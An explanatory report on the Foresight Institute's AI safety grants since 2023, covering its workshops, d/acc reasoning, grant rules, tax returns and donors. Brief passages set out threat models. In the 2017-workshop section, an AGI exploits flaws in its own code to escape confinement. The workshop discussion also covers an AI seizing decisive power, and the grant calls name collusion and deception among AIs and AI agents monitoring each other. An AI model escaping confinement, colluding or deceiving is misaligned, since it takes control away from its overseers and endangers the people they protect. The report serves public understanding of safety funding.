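# The Foresight Institute's AI Grants and Existential Hope Program Since 2023

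## What is the Foresight Institute, and why does it fund AI safety?

The Foresight Institute is a small nonprofit research organization in San Francisco that supports early-stage work on the security of AI systems, neurotechnology (tools that read or influence the brain), longevity biotechnology, nanotechnology and space. It also runs a program called Existential Hope, about what good long-term futures could look like. It mostly supports other people's research, through grants, prizes, a fellowship, seminars, workshops and a conference called Vision Weekend. In August 2023 it began making grants for AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. It offered the money for computer security, brain research and the study of cooperation among many AIs, areas it thought other funders were neglecting.

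The Foresight Institute's staff page lists 13 people, including two advisors, a part-time finance chief and an interim communications manager. The president and chief executive is Allison Duettmann, whose master's degree in philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics focused on AI safety. According to the biography in *There's a window of two or three years*, a 2026 interview by SPRIND, Germany's federal innovation agency, she helped start the AI grants and a prize for computer security, and founded the Existential Hope website. She also advises the Filecoin Foundation, which supports a decentralized data-storage network. AI safety people and cryptocurrency people have mixed at Foresight for years, and the grants grew out of those contacts.

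### From nanotechnology to AI

Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and James C. Bennett founded Foresight in 1986. Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, published the same year, argued that molecule-sized machines would one day build almost anything atom by atom, and that they could be catastrophic if used as weapons or if self-copying ones escaped control. Drexler doubted that bans would hold, and he wanted responsible countries to develop the technology first and build defenses before anyone built the weapons. The book also had a chapter on thinking machines, and Duettmann told an Intel podcast that Foresight had been interested in AI since its early years.

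Drexler's version of nanotechnology never attracted the big funders. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2003 that Drexler's proposed molecular assemblers were physically impossible, which Drexler disputed. US federal nanotechnology funding went largely to materials science and nanoscale devices. Foresight therefore spent decades promoting a field that larger institutions passed over, which may partly explain its later interest in neglected subjects.

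Foresight also kept a circle of programmers from those years. Peterson proposed the term "open source software" in 1998, for programs whose code anyone may read, change and share. The computer scientist Mark S. Miller, who wrote with Drexler in the 1980s about running computer systems as markets, is now chief scientist of Agoric, a company that builds smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically). Miller specializes in capability-based security. In most computer systems, a program can access nearly everything its user can, so one malicious program can do enormous damage. In a capability system, each program has only the specific permissions it has been given, so an attacker who takes over one program gets little else. Dean Tribble, also of Agoric, sits on Foresight's board with Peterson and Bennett. Given this background, the group was likely to see AI as a computer-security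 problem.

### The AI workshops, 2017 to 2022

Foresight's current AI work dates from 2017. At a conference in Los Angeles that March, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann presented a paper on decentralized ways to reduce catastrophic risks, according to the institute's overview of its workshops. In August, the institute held the first of a series of yearly meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

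Everitt, Lea and Hutter's 2018 survey of AGI safety research defines AGI as a system that "equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks". A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all fields. Both raise concerns about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold. A system more capable than its makers, with goals they did not intend, might be impossible to stop or correct. Most technical work on this danger is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

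Twenty-two people attended the 2017 meeting, including some from Google Brain, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reported estimates of AGI's arrival that ranged from 0 to 80 years away. One way to reach zero was to count human civilization as a superintelligence already. Many participants put significant probability on less than 25 years, and the group did not dismiss 5 to 10 years, though it was skeptical that anyone could estimate such dates well. The advice was to prefer safety work that helps across many timelines and, at the margin, to favor work that would matter if AGI came early.

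Computer security fits that advice. Even if researchers solved alignment completely, the resulting AGI would run on hardware and software full of vulnerabilities. Outsiders could break in and reprogram it, an ordinary bug could make it malfunction, or it could find flaws in its own code and use them to escape confinement. The same vulnerabilities already threaten power grids and vehicles, so fixing them is useful even if AGI never arrives. Duettmann noted that most of the needed techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. The obstacle is a multi-trillion-dollar stock of insecure software that hardly anyone wants to rebuild.

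Some people at the meeting questioned whether more security was better. They said that a country or company with a lead in AI might hack a rival to slow it down, which would kill fewer people than bombing it and might buy time for safety work. Others answered that such attacks could destabilize the situation, and the group did not settle the question.

It also split over whether AGI would be safer in a unipolar world, where a single government, company or AI has decisive power, or a multipolar one, where many AIs, people and institutions hold power and none dominates. The case for a multipolar world rests on the record of totalitarian regimes and the corruption that concentrated power invites. The case for a unipolar world is that a clear leader can slow down, while close competitors cut corners. But rivals have every reason to threaten a would-be hegemon, perhaps with nuclear weapons. And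 a multipolar world may stay safe in the long run only if defense keeps beating offense as technology changes, since otherwise anyone who gets a brief military edge has a strong reason to strike before it disappears.

About fifty people took part in the 2018 meeting on the United States and China. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) treated coordination as a way to keep rival developers from racing, which would give researchers more time to work on alignment and security. They recommended early cooperation on low-stakes issues to set precedents for harder ones. They also recommended seL4, an operating system kernel with a mathematical proof of its security, and outreach to sympathetic people in cryptocurrency.

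By 2019 Duettmann, Miller and Peterson had taken a side on the question that the first meeting left open. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019) summarized an early draft of the three's book, which became *Gaming the Future*. They argue that civilization is already superintelligent, in the sense that it solves problems far better than any individual can. It has no goals of its own, but to the extent that it grows out of voluntary dealings, it tends, imperfectly, toward changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. They conclude that the safest course is to bring AIs into this web of exchange as many separate participants with different goals, and to prevent any one of them from taking over. The plan depends on computer security, because trade is only voluntary if neither party can break into the other's systems.

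The three thought this would sidestep hard questions about what aligning software with human values even means, though it is not obvious that it does. At the same meeting, the economist Robin Hanson chaired a session on what could go wrong in a world with many AIs and no takeover. The group asked whether people would lose influence, and whether competition over several generations could erode human values or even consciousness. Exchange protects people while they have something to offer or defenses that hold, and a population of much more capable AIs could put both in doubt. Duettmann has continued to treat the question as unsettled. The program of Funding the Commons (2025), a San Francisco conference, lists her with a workshop on whether a beneficial decentralized AI future is viable, given that many short-term forecasts assume a unipolar one.

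From 2020 the workshops focused more on security and cryptography, where Foresight already had contacts. In October 2022 Miller chaired a two-day meeting that brought staff from OpenAI and Anthropic together with cryptographers and blockchain developers. Miller's talk was about the poor security of the systems people use to cooperate. Miller said that the limits of human effort had so far restrained attackers, but that AI was already changing that. Duettmann and King (2022), in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, described the overlap of cryptography, security and AI as "still underfunded" and little noticed by specialists in each field. Ten months later, Foresight was offering grants for work in this area.

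### Choosing which technologies to speed up

The grants are based on differential technology development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2002. The idea is that it is hard to stop a technology for good, but people can often influence the order in which technologies arrive, so they should speed up protective ones relative to dangerous ones. For example, a vaccine platform is far more useful if it exists before an engineered pandemic than if it arrives a year after. In its 2023 call for proposals, Foresight asked applicants in every funding area to think in these terms.

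In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the Ethereum blockchain, named a related outlook d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. The essay came shortly after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for building technology as fast as possible, while a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was urging the same for AI. Buterin agreed with much of this, including that technology has done people enormous good and that delaying it also harms people. But he opposed speeding up everything, because some technologies help attackers more than defenders and because AI could end humanity or give a few people permanent control.

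Buterin argued that better defenses reduce the need for central control as well as the damage from attacks. Small communities can look after themselves when defending is easy, as Switzerland could behind its mountains. If attacking is easier, people live at the mercy of the strong or accept a powerful protector, who may later threaten them. The defenses he suggested included clean indoor air against pandemics, cryptographic proofs that let people verify a fact without seeing private data, and crowd-sourced corrections to misleading posts. He was also interested in connecting brains more closely to computers, so that people could keep up with AI.

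This puts d/acc at odds with unqualified accelerationists, who do not want anyone picking between technologies, and with people who would put AI under a single world authority. D/acc also has trouble with technologies that help both attackers and defenders, such as a program that finds software flaws, which is equally useful for fixing them and for breaking in. And d/acc tries to meet the condition that worried participants in 2017, that defense must keep its advantage as technology changes, but it cannot guarantee this.

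Buterin's essay appeared three months after Foresight's grants opened, so the program did not come from him. Foresight and Buterin had arrived at similar views, partly through the same cryptocurrency circles. Foresight has since adopted his term, d/acc. In the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), Erkers, who runs Existential Hope, discussed d/acc as one of two alternatives to a race toward AGI. Duettmann is also concerned about concentrated power, and in the SPRIND interview she calls for "keeping power distributed enough that someone outside the lab can credibly object."

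### The case for the grants

In 2023, Foresight reasoned that AGI might come soon and that most funders of AI safety backed the alignment of individual AI systems. It concluded that other technical fields that could also reduce the danger were therefore short of money, and that a small funder should support them.

The Foresight Institute opened its launch announcement by citing the potential for "shorter AGI timelines" and called its chosen areas underexplored. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, it also called them under-funded and reported that it had run out of money with 12 applications left that it thought worth supporting. It later made an explicit comparison with other funders in a single clause of its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025): "many funders focus on aligning AI systems". It gave no figures for what others were spending.

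The argument resembles reasoning common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its members commonly ask how neglected a problem is, as well as how big and how solvable. Foresight was on good terms with the movement. Several organizations at its early workshops had close ties to effective altruism, and in 2023 Foresight scheduled two of its events as satellites of effective-altruist conferences.

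Neglect alone does not make a field worth funding, though, since funders may have had good reasons to decide against it. A dozen good applications that went unfunded are evidence that researchers want to do the work, but not that it would make AGI safer. The emphasis on speed also suits some of Foresight's areas better than others. Security work can help within a year or two, but whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave like it, is a much longer project and may come too late if AGI is near. Foresight responded by asking whether neurotechnology "could be sped up enough" and by inviting cheaper substitutes that learn to imitate an organism without copying its whole brain.

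On Manifund, the Foresight Institute said one likely way it could fail was that its three areas would "turn out to not be impactful to AI safety", so that even successful projects would achieve little. Its call for proposals offered funding to study why each area might be a bad place to focus.

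## How do its AI grants work, and how have they changed since 2023?

Foresight makes its AI grants through public calls for proposals in the areas it wants to support. Anyone may apply, and staff and outside advisors choose among the applications. The announced budget rose from about $1 million a year in 2023 to about $5 million in 2025, then fell to about $3 million. Over the same period, the calls became more specific, and since late 2025 Foresight has preferred grantees who will work at its offices and use AI for much of the work.

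| Call | Areas | Announced yearly budget | Size of grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | Brain research; security and cryptography; cooperation among many AIs | $1–1.2 million | Not stated |
| November 2024 | The same three, plus research automation and forecasting | $1.5–2 million | Not stated |
| January 2025 | The same four | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
| Mid-2025 | The same four, narrowed to twelve directions | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
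| Late 2025 (nodes program) | Seven, including longevity and nanotechnology | About $3 million | $10,000–100,000 |
| Closed October 31, 2026 | Seven topics in three "layers" | Not stated | $30,000–100,000, sometimes more |

### The AI safety grants, 2023 to 2025

The Foresight Institute's first call for applications was loosely defined. Under "safe multipolar scenarios", for example, Foresight invited work on game theory, simulations of many AIs, ways to prevent collusion and deception, and "other concrete approaches". Applicants sent a short summary, a budget, their background and at least two references. Foresight reviewed applications as they arrived and aimed to reply within eight weeks.

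The grant program soon had more applicants than it could support. Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) reported more than 50 applications and two grants, of $52,682 and $70,000. Three months after the launch, Foresight counted more than 80 applications and three grants, and thought fifteen applicants deserved funding. The first ten grants totaled $440,000, an average of $44,000 each, and Foresight said it had often paid only the low end of what applicants requested.

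In November 2024 the Foresight Institute added a fourth area, research automation and forecasting, explaining little more than that the field continues to evolve. If AGI is close, safety researchers will need to work faster, so the addition makes sense on Foresight's assumptions. But a tool that speeds up research in general also speeds up the building of more capable AI. Such a tool fits differential technology development only if safety researchers gain more from it than everyone else does, and Foresight did not ask applicants to show that. Foresight also replaced rolling review with quarterly deadlines, which make it easier to compare proposals.

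About two months later the budget nearly tripled. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set no minimum or maximum grant and asked applicants to propose what they thought they needed. Its list of exclusions began with "General AI alignment research", so a researcher with a new training method for making chatbots more honest would have had to seek funding elsewhere, unless the work also belonged to one of the four areas.

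Foresight did not define "general", but the word matters because in mid-2025 it asked for proposals for a specific kind of alignment research, training AI models on brain and behavioral data so that they would behave more safely. Its other exclusions were clearer. It would not fund AI applications in healthcare, medical research, education or business, or projects in fields other than AI safety.

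The mid-2025 calls kept the four areas but named twelve directions within them. Foresight wanted, among other things, AI systems that find software flaws, AI mediators that help negotiators reach agreement, and open-source agents that read papers and design experiments. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) discouraged general proposals, which it said would face "a far higher standard".

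Specific requests help a small staff handle many applications, and they save applicants from guessing what the funder wants. They also require the funder to know in advance what is worth doing. Yet by January 2025 Foresight had stopped inviting applicants to study why its areas might be bad choices, though they could still have proposed this under "other approaches".

### Nodes and narrower questions

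In late 2025 the Foresight Institute launched the nodes program, which combines grants with computing power and free workspace in San Francisco and Berlin. People could also apply for the workspace or the computing power without a grant. The old subjects continued under new names. Security became two areas, automated defense and privacy, and forecasting became part of a broader area on tools for science. The AI grants also began to cover longevity biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, two of Foresight's older interests.

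This was a larger change than the new names suggest. Foresight had refused to fund AI for medical research a few months earlier, but now it invited AI projects on gene therapy and biostasis, the preservation of organs or bodies for later revival. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* says the AI safety criteria "do not apply" to longevity and nanotechnology. The program had become partly a general science fund, with a smaller announced budget, though Foresight said the safety areas would get the larger grants.

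The upper figure for a typical grant also fell, from more than $300,000 in early 2025 to $100,000. It is much less clear that grants are smaller than in 2023. The first ten averaged less than $50,000, so the large grants of 2025 may have been the exception.

Foresight paused applications in mid-2026 while it prepared another set of calls. It promised "Fewer, sharper questions, backed by more meaningful funding" in a notice reproduced in *AI Safety Research*, a listing on the grant-search site Granted AI. The call that followed raised the usual minimum grant from $10,000 to $30,000. The usual maximum stayed at $100,000, with larger sums possible "for the right project".

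The call had three layers. The first was local compute, AI hardware that its users own and control. In *I. Local Compute*, Foresight Institute asks for work including a prototype cluster that an ordinary person could run at home, software that lets people operate it without expert knowledge, and a business case for selling it.

Foresight Institute's *II. Coordination and accountability* describes the second layer, which has three topics. One is cooperation in large groups of people and AIs, including ways for AI agents to monitor one another without a central authority. Another is when human control of AI helps. Foresight thinks control is worth keeping where it improves results, where people have a right to it even if it has drawbacks, and where giving it up would be irreversible. In other cases, it argues, a human supervisor may add nothing and may hide the fact that nobody is in charge.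 It wants evidence and decision rules for telling these cases apart.

The remaining topic in that layer is insurance. An insurer that covered an AI company would have a financial reason to examine its security and past accidents, and could charge careless companies more. That would give people outside the labs and the government a way to assess risk. But Foresight acknowledges that the worst AI disasters would cost far more than any insurer could pay. Because an insurer can lose only what it owns, it has little reason to care how much worse a disaster gets beyond that point. Foresight therefore asks for work on alternatives such as liability for near-misses, pools in which developers insure each other, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens.

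Foresight Institute's *III. AI-first science* covers the third layer: automated nanotechnology, whole brain emulation, and medical work that replaces old tissue, enhances people or preserves organs. Foresight says a good transition to advanced AI makes this work possible. Whole brain emulation is more directly linked to AI risk, because Foresight hopes an emulated mind could be a safer alternative to a misaligned AI.

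Computer security and forecasting are no longer separate areas. Security still appears within other topics, such as the setup of local clusters and insurers' assessments of AI companies, but Foresight no longer makes a general request for tools that find and fix software flaws. This is surprising because much of its case for the program began with insecure software. Foresight says that the areas it left out also matter, and that it chose areas that are neglected and that suit it. Perhaps it no longer considers security neglected.

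The outcome of the round is not yet known. Foresight estimates that review takes about three months, which would put decisions around the end of January 2027. On November 29, 2026, its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* page listed no winners from the round, though it had a new appeal for technical advisors. The page named six undated grantees above a list of earlier ones, but the same six were already there in October, before the deadline, so they are not from this round.

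### The preference for AI-first, on-site projects

Since the nodes program began, Foresight has given priority to what it calls AI-first projects, in which AI does most of the work. In September 2026 it said it was looking for projects that would have been too expensive, slow or complex without AI, not existing research programs with AI added. It wanted applicants to find a narrow bottleneck, propose something they could build, test or measure, and spend on computing and automation rather than "large team budgets".

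In brain mapping, for example, software can trace the connections between neurons in images of brain tissue, but people spend a great deal of time correcting its mistakes. A conventional proposal might be to hire more people to make the corrections, while an AI-first proposal might be to train a model to make them and measure how much cheaper each map becomes.

The rule suits Foresight's budget, since $100,000 pays for few people in San Francisco but a lot of computing. It also reflects the belief that AI will improve quickly, because projects that run on AI can improve with it. The rule is less useful when the main obstacle is something AI can't handle alone. A team that wants to revive a preserved organ still needs a laboratory, and somebody has to persuade insurers to offer a new kind of policy. Small teams also have fewer people to notice when an AI system makes a plausible mistake, which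 is especially important in safety research.

Foresight strongly favors people who will use its workspaces, arguing that much of their value comes from grantees working near each other. Until September 2026 it said it would consider funding-only applications "only in exceptional cases". It dropped that sentence in October but kept its strong preference for people who work at a node regularly or come for short, intensive visits. Established scientists may find even this difficult. Earlier grantees include researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of New South Wales in Sydney, who could visit but could hardly move their laboratories. The rule favors independent researchers and young companies, and probably people who already live near one of the two cities.

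### What happens to an application

Individuals, nonprofits and companies can apply for the Foresight Institute's AI grants, but a company has to explain why it needs a grant. On the form used in late 2024, applicants gave a summary of one or two sentences, a longer proposal and two references. They also chose whether to let outside advisors read the whole application.

Staff first check whether each proposal is in scope and good enough to consider, and send those that are to technical advisors. In January 2025 Foresight promised at least three advisors and a 15-minute interview for every proposal that reached this stage. By mid-2025 it had dropped the three-advisor minimum and made the interview optional, and in 2026 it said only that it might send questions or arrange a short call. Foresight does not tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, because it has too many applicants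 to give individual feedback.

They may have a second chance at funding. Since 2026, applicants have been able to let Foresight share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors consider the same applications. The launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, said the platform planned a funding round every three months and expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first. This pool is much larger than Foresight's own and includes effective-altruist funders. Donors who like the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the rest. Foresight chooses which applications to share, so applicants who opt in aren't guaranteed consideration by these donors.

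If Foresight approves the grant, the engineers must pass due diligence. They provide an itemized budget, a project plan and tax documents, and they report any bankruptcy or criminal proceedings. The published terms also require them to declare any connections to Foresight, but contain no rule about who then makes the decision. Such connections are common in this small community. For example, Foresight lists Mark Miller, Duettmann's co-author, among the people it has funded.

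Most grantees receive the whole sum at once. For large projects that last several years, Foresight may pay in installments and release each one after the grantee has met the previous milestones. Grantees can spend up to 10% of their direct research costs on overhead, such as rent and administration, if it supports the project. The engineers could therefore spend $80,000 on research and $8,000 on overhead. This limit is less of a problem for an independent team with a free office than for a university. Many American universities charge the federal government 50% or more for overhead, so a university that accepts a Foresight grant may have to cover part of the cost itself.

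Grantees report on their spending and progress. Under the 2025 rules they had to report twice a year, and they are now asked for brief updates at regular intervals. They must also release their code, data and other results as open source. This was only a preference in the first version of the nodes program, with room for exceptions, but the 2026 call requires it and states no exceptions.

Open release makes sense for a home cluster, which is useful only if other people can copy it. Releasing a program that finds security holes, or some work in nanotechnology and biology, could be harmful because attackers can download it too. Foresight says in the local-compute call that both openness and centralization can be dangerous, but it does not tell applicants what to do with a result that is unsafe to publish, though it could make exceptions privately.

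### High risk, with results in three years

For the October 2026 round, Foresight listed seven criteria:

- how well the project fits the topic
- how much it could reduce existential risk from AI, with significant advances within short timelines
- whether it can make meaningful progress before AGI arrives, with concrete results in one to three years
- whether it is AI-first
- whether the applicants can carry it out, with priority for strong teams that have proven expertise
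- whether it is high-risk and high-reward
- whether the results will be open source

Five of these date from January 2025, and Foresight added the AI-first and open-source criteria later. It has also stopped exempting longevity and nanotechnology from the safety criteria. Taken literally, the criteria now require a proposal to preserve human organs to compete on how much it reduces the risk from AI. That may be an oversight, because the requirement is a poor fit for a layer devoted to what people could do after AI has gone well.

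Foresight gives the criteria no weights, so it is hard to know what happens when they conflict. The obvious conflict is between speculative projects and quick results, though some projects can satisfy both. For example, a researcher might spend a year testing whether a model trained on recordings of a mouse's behavior and brain activity can predict what the mouse does next. Small grants are well suited to a project like this, which could easily fail but would be valuable if it succeeded, and would give Foresight an answer within the year.

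Projects with a distant payoff fit much less well. Nobody expects a $100,000 grant to produce an emulated human brain or a molecular factory within three years. Foresight asks only for "meaningful progress" in that time, so an applicant can propose an intermediate step, such as a cheaper way to scan tissue. But that step may carry little risk, and the reward depends on much later work. In its criterion on existential risk, Foresight also asks for significant advances within short timelines, which makes it harder for these projects to fit.

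The payment rules can also make teams cautious. If their next installment depends on a milestone, they have good reason to promise one they are sure to reach. Foresight pays most grants all at once, so this mainly affects the largest projects, where it also has the most to lose.

It is also unclear how much failure Foresight would accept. In its early appeal for donations, it said that one of the program's two most likely failures was that most projects would disappoint or miss their milestones. But if the projects really are high-risk, most of them should miss. A funder that wants such projects has to judge the portfolio by its few successes and be willing to describe the rest as reasonable bets. Otherwise, applicants will learn to present safe work as ambitious.

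## Where does the money come from, and how much has been paid out?

Foresight paid about $2.3 million in grants in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to its tax returns. That total includes grants outside AI safety, which the returns do not list separately. The money comes mainly from private donors. The largest donor to have disclosed its gifts is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other powerful technologies, but it gave mostly for Existential Hope. The first AI grants were funded by a recurring donation of about $1 million a year from a donor Foresight did not name when it described the program on Manifund.

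### Income and reserves

American nonprofits of Foresight's size have to file a public tax return every year. These figures are from ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, part of the news organization's database of returns:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $2,404,522 | $3,557,013 | $9,356,634 |
| Of which donations | $2,382,693 | $2,917,305 | $8,006,985 |
| Expenses | $1,966,829 | $2,623,084 | $3,749,519 |
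| Net assets at end of year | $1,919,262 | $3,024,315 | $8,887,580 |

Foresight had been much smaller only a few years earlier, with revenue of about $500,000 in 2020.

Most of the 2024 jump in revenue came from one noncash donation of $4,486,088, listed in Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, a more detailed copy of that year's return. Foresight put the gift in a catch-all category and valued it at market price. The public copy withholds donors' names. Without this gift, revenue would have been about $4.9 million, still 37% more than in 2023. Conference income also grew, from $333,833 to $575,642, and Foresight made $743,801 by selling assets, about three times as much as the year before.

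Foresight could not spend all of this freely. By the end of 2024, donors had restricted the use of $4.2 million of its net assets, up from $0.4 million a year earlier. Foresight also put $2.4 million into a new term endowment, a fund whose principal it has to keep for some period. Foresight Institute's *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024) mentioned a plan for a $20 million endowment for whole brain emulation, but it is not clear whether the two endowments are connected.

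The return also gives some idea of how much Foresight depends on large donors. To qualify as a public charity, it has to show that its support is reasonably broad. The test covers five years and excludes anything a private donor gave above 2% of total support, or about $327,000 for 2020 to 2024. Of the $15.2 million in donations, $6.6 million was above that limit. The share of Foresight's income that counted as public support fell from 76% to 53% in a year. That is still well above the one-third the law requires, but Foresight clearly depends heavily on a few donors.

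### The donors who can be identified

The Future of Life Institute has made at least four grants to Foresight, the largest of which was $1 million for Existential Hope. The page about that grant, Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023), is from July 2023, but the grant is listed in Future of Life Institute's *2022 Grants*. The only Foresight grant in Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* is $290,000 for Existential Hope and the Tech Tree program, which maps the steps toward future technologies. That grant has a separate page with the same title, Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023).

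The grant to expand Existential Hope has a similar gap in dates. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) gives the amount as $485,000, and Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* also lists the grant. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a summary of the funder's tax filings, lists the remaining grant of $247,000 for a course and toolbox on imagining future worlds.

Foresight's other identifiable donors gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications for wealthy donors, who then decide what to give. The fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz also gave to Foresight through the fund. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, the largest effective-altruist funder.

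| Donor | Year | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | 2022 | $1,000,000 | Existential Hope |
| Future of Life Institute | 2023 | $290,000 | Existential Hope and Tech Tree |
| Future of Life Institute | Probably 2024 | $247,000 | Worldbuilding course and toolbox |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $485,000 | Expanding Existential Hope |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2022 | $80,000 | General support |
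| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $51,000 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $175,000 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2026 | $769,000, plus $293,000 listed separately | General support |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 2026 | $51,000 | General support |

Most of these figures are amounts the two organizations recommended, so the actual payments could differ. Tallinn's support still clearly grew, with the $769,000 in 2026 being two and a half times the previous three gifts combined.

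None of these donations is specifically for the AI grants. Foresight can spend general support on them, but that support was small until 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's money was for other work. The gifts in the table therefore cannot account for most of what Foresight has spent on AI safety.

Foresight also receives some money on behalf of other groups. In 2021 Tallinn gave $485,000 to support the AI Objectives Institute, a research group, with Foresight as the receiving charity. According to Intellispect, another database of returns, Foresight paid that group $436,500 in 2022. This is exactly 90% of Tallinn's gift, so Foresight may have kept the rest as a handling fee, which charities often charge for this service. Payments like this appear in Foresight's accounts but are not evidence of what Foresight itself would choose to fund.

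### The first round of AI grants

The Foresight Institute gave the fullest account of the program's early finances in its appeal on Manifund. It had a recurring donation dedicated to the AI grants. Foresight gave the first ten projects a total of $440,000, but thought they could have made good use of $2.4 million. It also wanted to support 12 other applicants but could not. Their requests totaled between $890,000 and $3.1 million.

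If those estimates are right, Foresight could have spent $3.3–5.5 million on the first set of applications, around ten times what it awarded. The upper end is close to the yearly budget it announced in January 2025. But nearly every funder could find uses for more money, and these estimates rest on applicants' requests and Foresight's own judgment of them, in an appeal for money.

Foresight described itself as out of money after awarding $440,000, which is a little odd given that it had about $1 million a year. It did not explain why, but the donation may have arrived in installments, or Foresight may have been saving some of it for later applicants.

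Foresight asked Manifund's users for $1 million, which it said would double its grantmaking without adding much overhead. It planned to spend 80% of whatever it raised on grants and 20% on administration, including advisors' fees, background checks and evaluation. If it split the recurring donation the same way, about $800,000 a year was left for grantees.

### What Foresight paid in 2024

Foresight paid $856,909 in grants in 2023 and $1,468,345 in 2024. Grants were its largest expense in 2024, ahead of staff costs of $981,991. Of the 2024 grants, $778,845 went to US organizations, $596,000 to recipients abroad and $93,500 to individuals in the United States.

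Siviq lists eleven US organizations, whose grants add up to the full $778,845:

| Recipient | Amount in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Empiriqal | $145,419 |
| FAR AI | $107,110 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $100,000 |
| Midfield Security | $90,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | $77,116 |
| MATS Research | $70,000 |
| Ashgro | $59,200 |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $50,000 |
| Neurotrust | $50,000 |
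| Open Collective Foundation | $20,000 |
| Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | $10,000 |

Foresight labeled the first nine grants "research grant" and the last two "general purpose". The research grants averaged about $83,000, nearly twice the average in the first round, although some may not have been for AI safety. Foresight reported all its grants under a single program that also covers workshops, prizes and fellowships, so the return does not show how much went to each.

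A few weeks before the end of 2024, Foresight told newsletter readers that it had distributed $1.5 million in AI safety grants that year. That is slightly more than the return shows for all grants. Excluding the two general-purpose grants, Foresight could have paid at most $1,438,345 for AI safety. It may have rounded up or counted grants it had approved but not yet paid. If the newsletter is roughly right, nearly all of the 2024 total was for AI safety.

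Some of these recipients also had substantial funding from elsewhere. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $383,000 for FAR AI, which does AI safety research, and $639,000 for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The year before, it had recommended $379,000 for the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies. Foresight's claim to support neglected work could still be true, because a well-funded organization can have a project that nobody else will fund. Judging the claim would require details of the projects, which the description "research grant" does not provide. Funding for Ashgro is even harder to interpret because Ashgro receives money on behalf of other groups.

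### Announced budgets and actual payments

For most of 2024, Foresight's announced budget for AI safety was $1–1.2 million a year. If nearly all of that year's grants were for AI safety, it paid out more than it had announced. Foresight had made only three AI grants by November 2023, so a good part of that year's $856,909 probably went to other things.

The much larger budget of $4.5–5.5 million, announced in January 2025, is harder to check. It is three to four times what Foresight paid in grants in 2024 and more than its total spending that year. Foresight had $4.7 million in unrestricted net assets at the start of 2025, so it might have funded one such year from its reserves, but it would have needed large new donations to continue. Identified gifts for 2025 total $660,000, mostly for Existential Hope.

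The 2025 tax return would help to settle this, but in June 2026 the newest return in Siviq's listing was still the one for 2024. Foresight filed that return on November 13, 2025. On the same schedule, it would file the 2025 return in November 2026, and public databases can take months to add new returns.

Even with that return, the comparison would be rough. Foresight's calls do not follow the tax year. It set a deadline of December 31, 2024, for one group of applications, so it would have paid any resulting grants in 2025. If Foresight approves $300,000 over three years and pays a third each year, it may count the whole amount toward its budget but report only $100,000 on the first year's return. Foresight could also spend less than it budgeted if it received too few good proposals.

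Other programs also complicate the 2025 figures. In late 2024 the Foresight Institute announced small grants for biology, nanotechnology and brain research, arguing that many new ideas need no more than $10,000 to get started. The announcement also listed AI security and brain emulation, which the AI safety grants covered too. Foresight Institute's *Fast Grants in Longevity Biotechnology & Molecular Nanotechnology* describes quick grants that came later. Foresight could therefore have paid out $5 million in 2025 without spending it all on AI safety, but a total of $2 million would mean that it paid out much less than it announced.

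### Evaluation and public records

Foresight told potential donors on Manifund that its administrative budget would cover an "impact evaluation" of the program and of individual grants, but it does not appear to have published one. Its newsletters and progress updates give totals and describe projects but do not compare what grantees promised with what they delivered.

Outsiders can check some of the finances. An independent accountant audited Foresight's 2024 statements. Foresight also told the tax authorities that it made no grants that year to its officers, directors, founders, major donors or members of its grant selection committee. That gives some reassurance about conflicts of interest, but it does not rule out grants to friends or co-authors.

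The research is much harder to assess from public records. American tax returns generally do not name individual grantees or grantees abroad, who together received 47% of the money in 2024. Foresight names many grantees on its website, but a reader cannot match them to these payments using the return alone. To judge whether the grants were worthwhile, an outsider would need each project's grant amount and milestones, the progress reports that grantees send to Foresight, and some idea of whether the work would have happened anyway.

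## What has it funded in computer security and cryptography?

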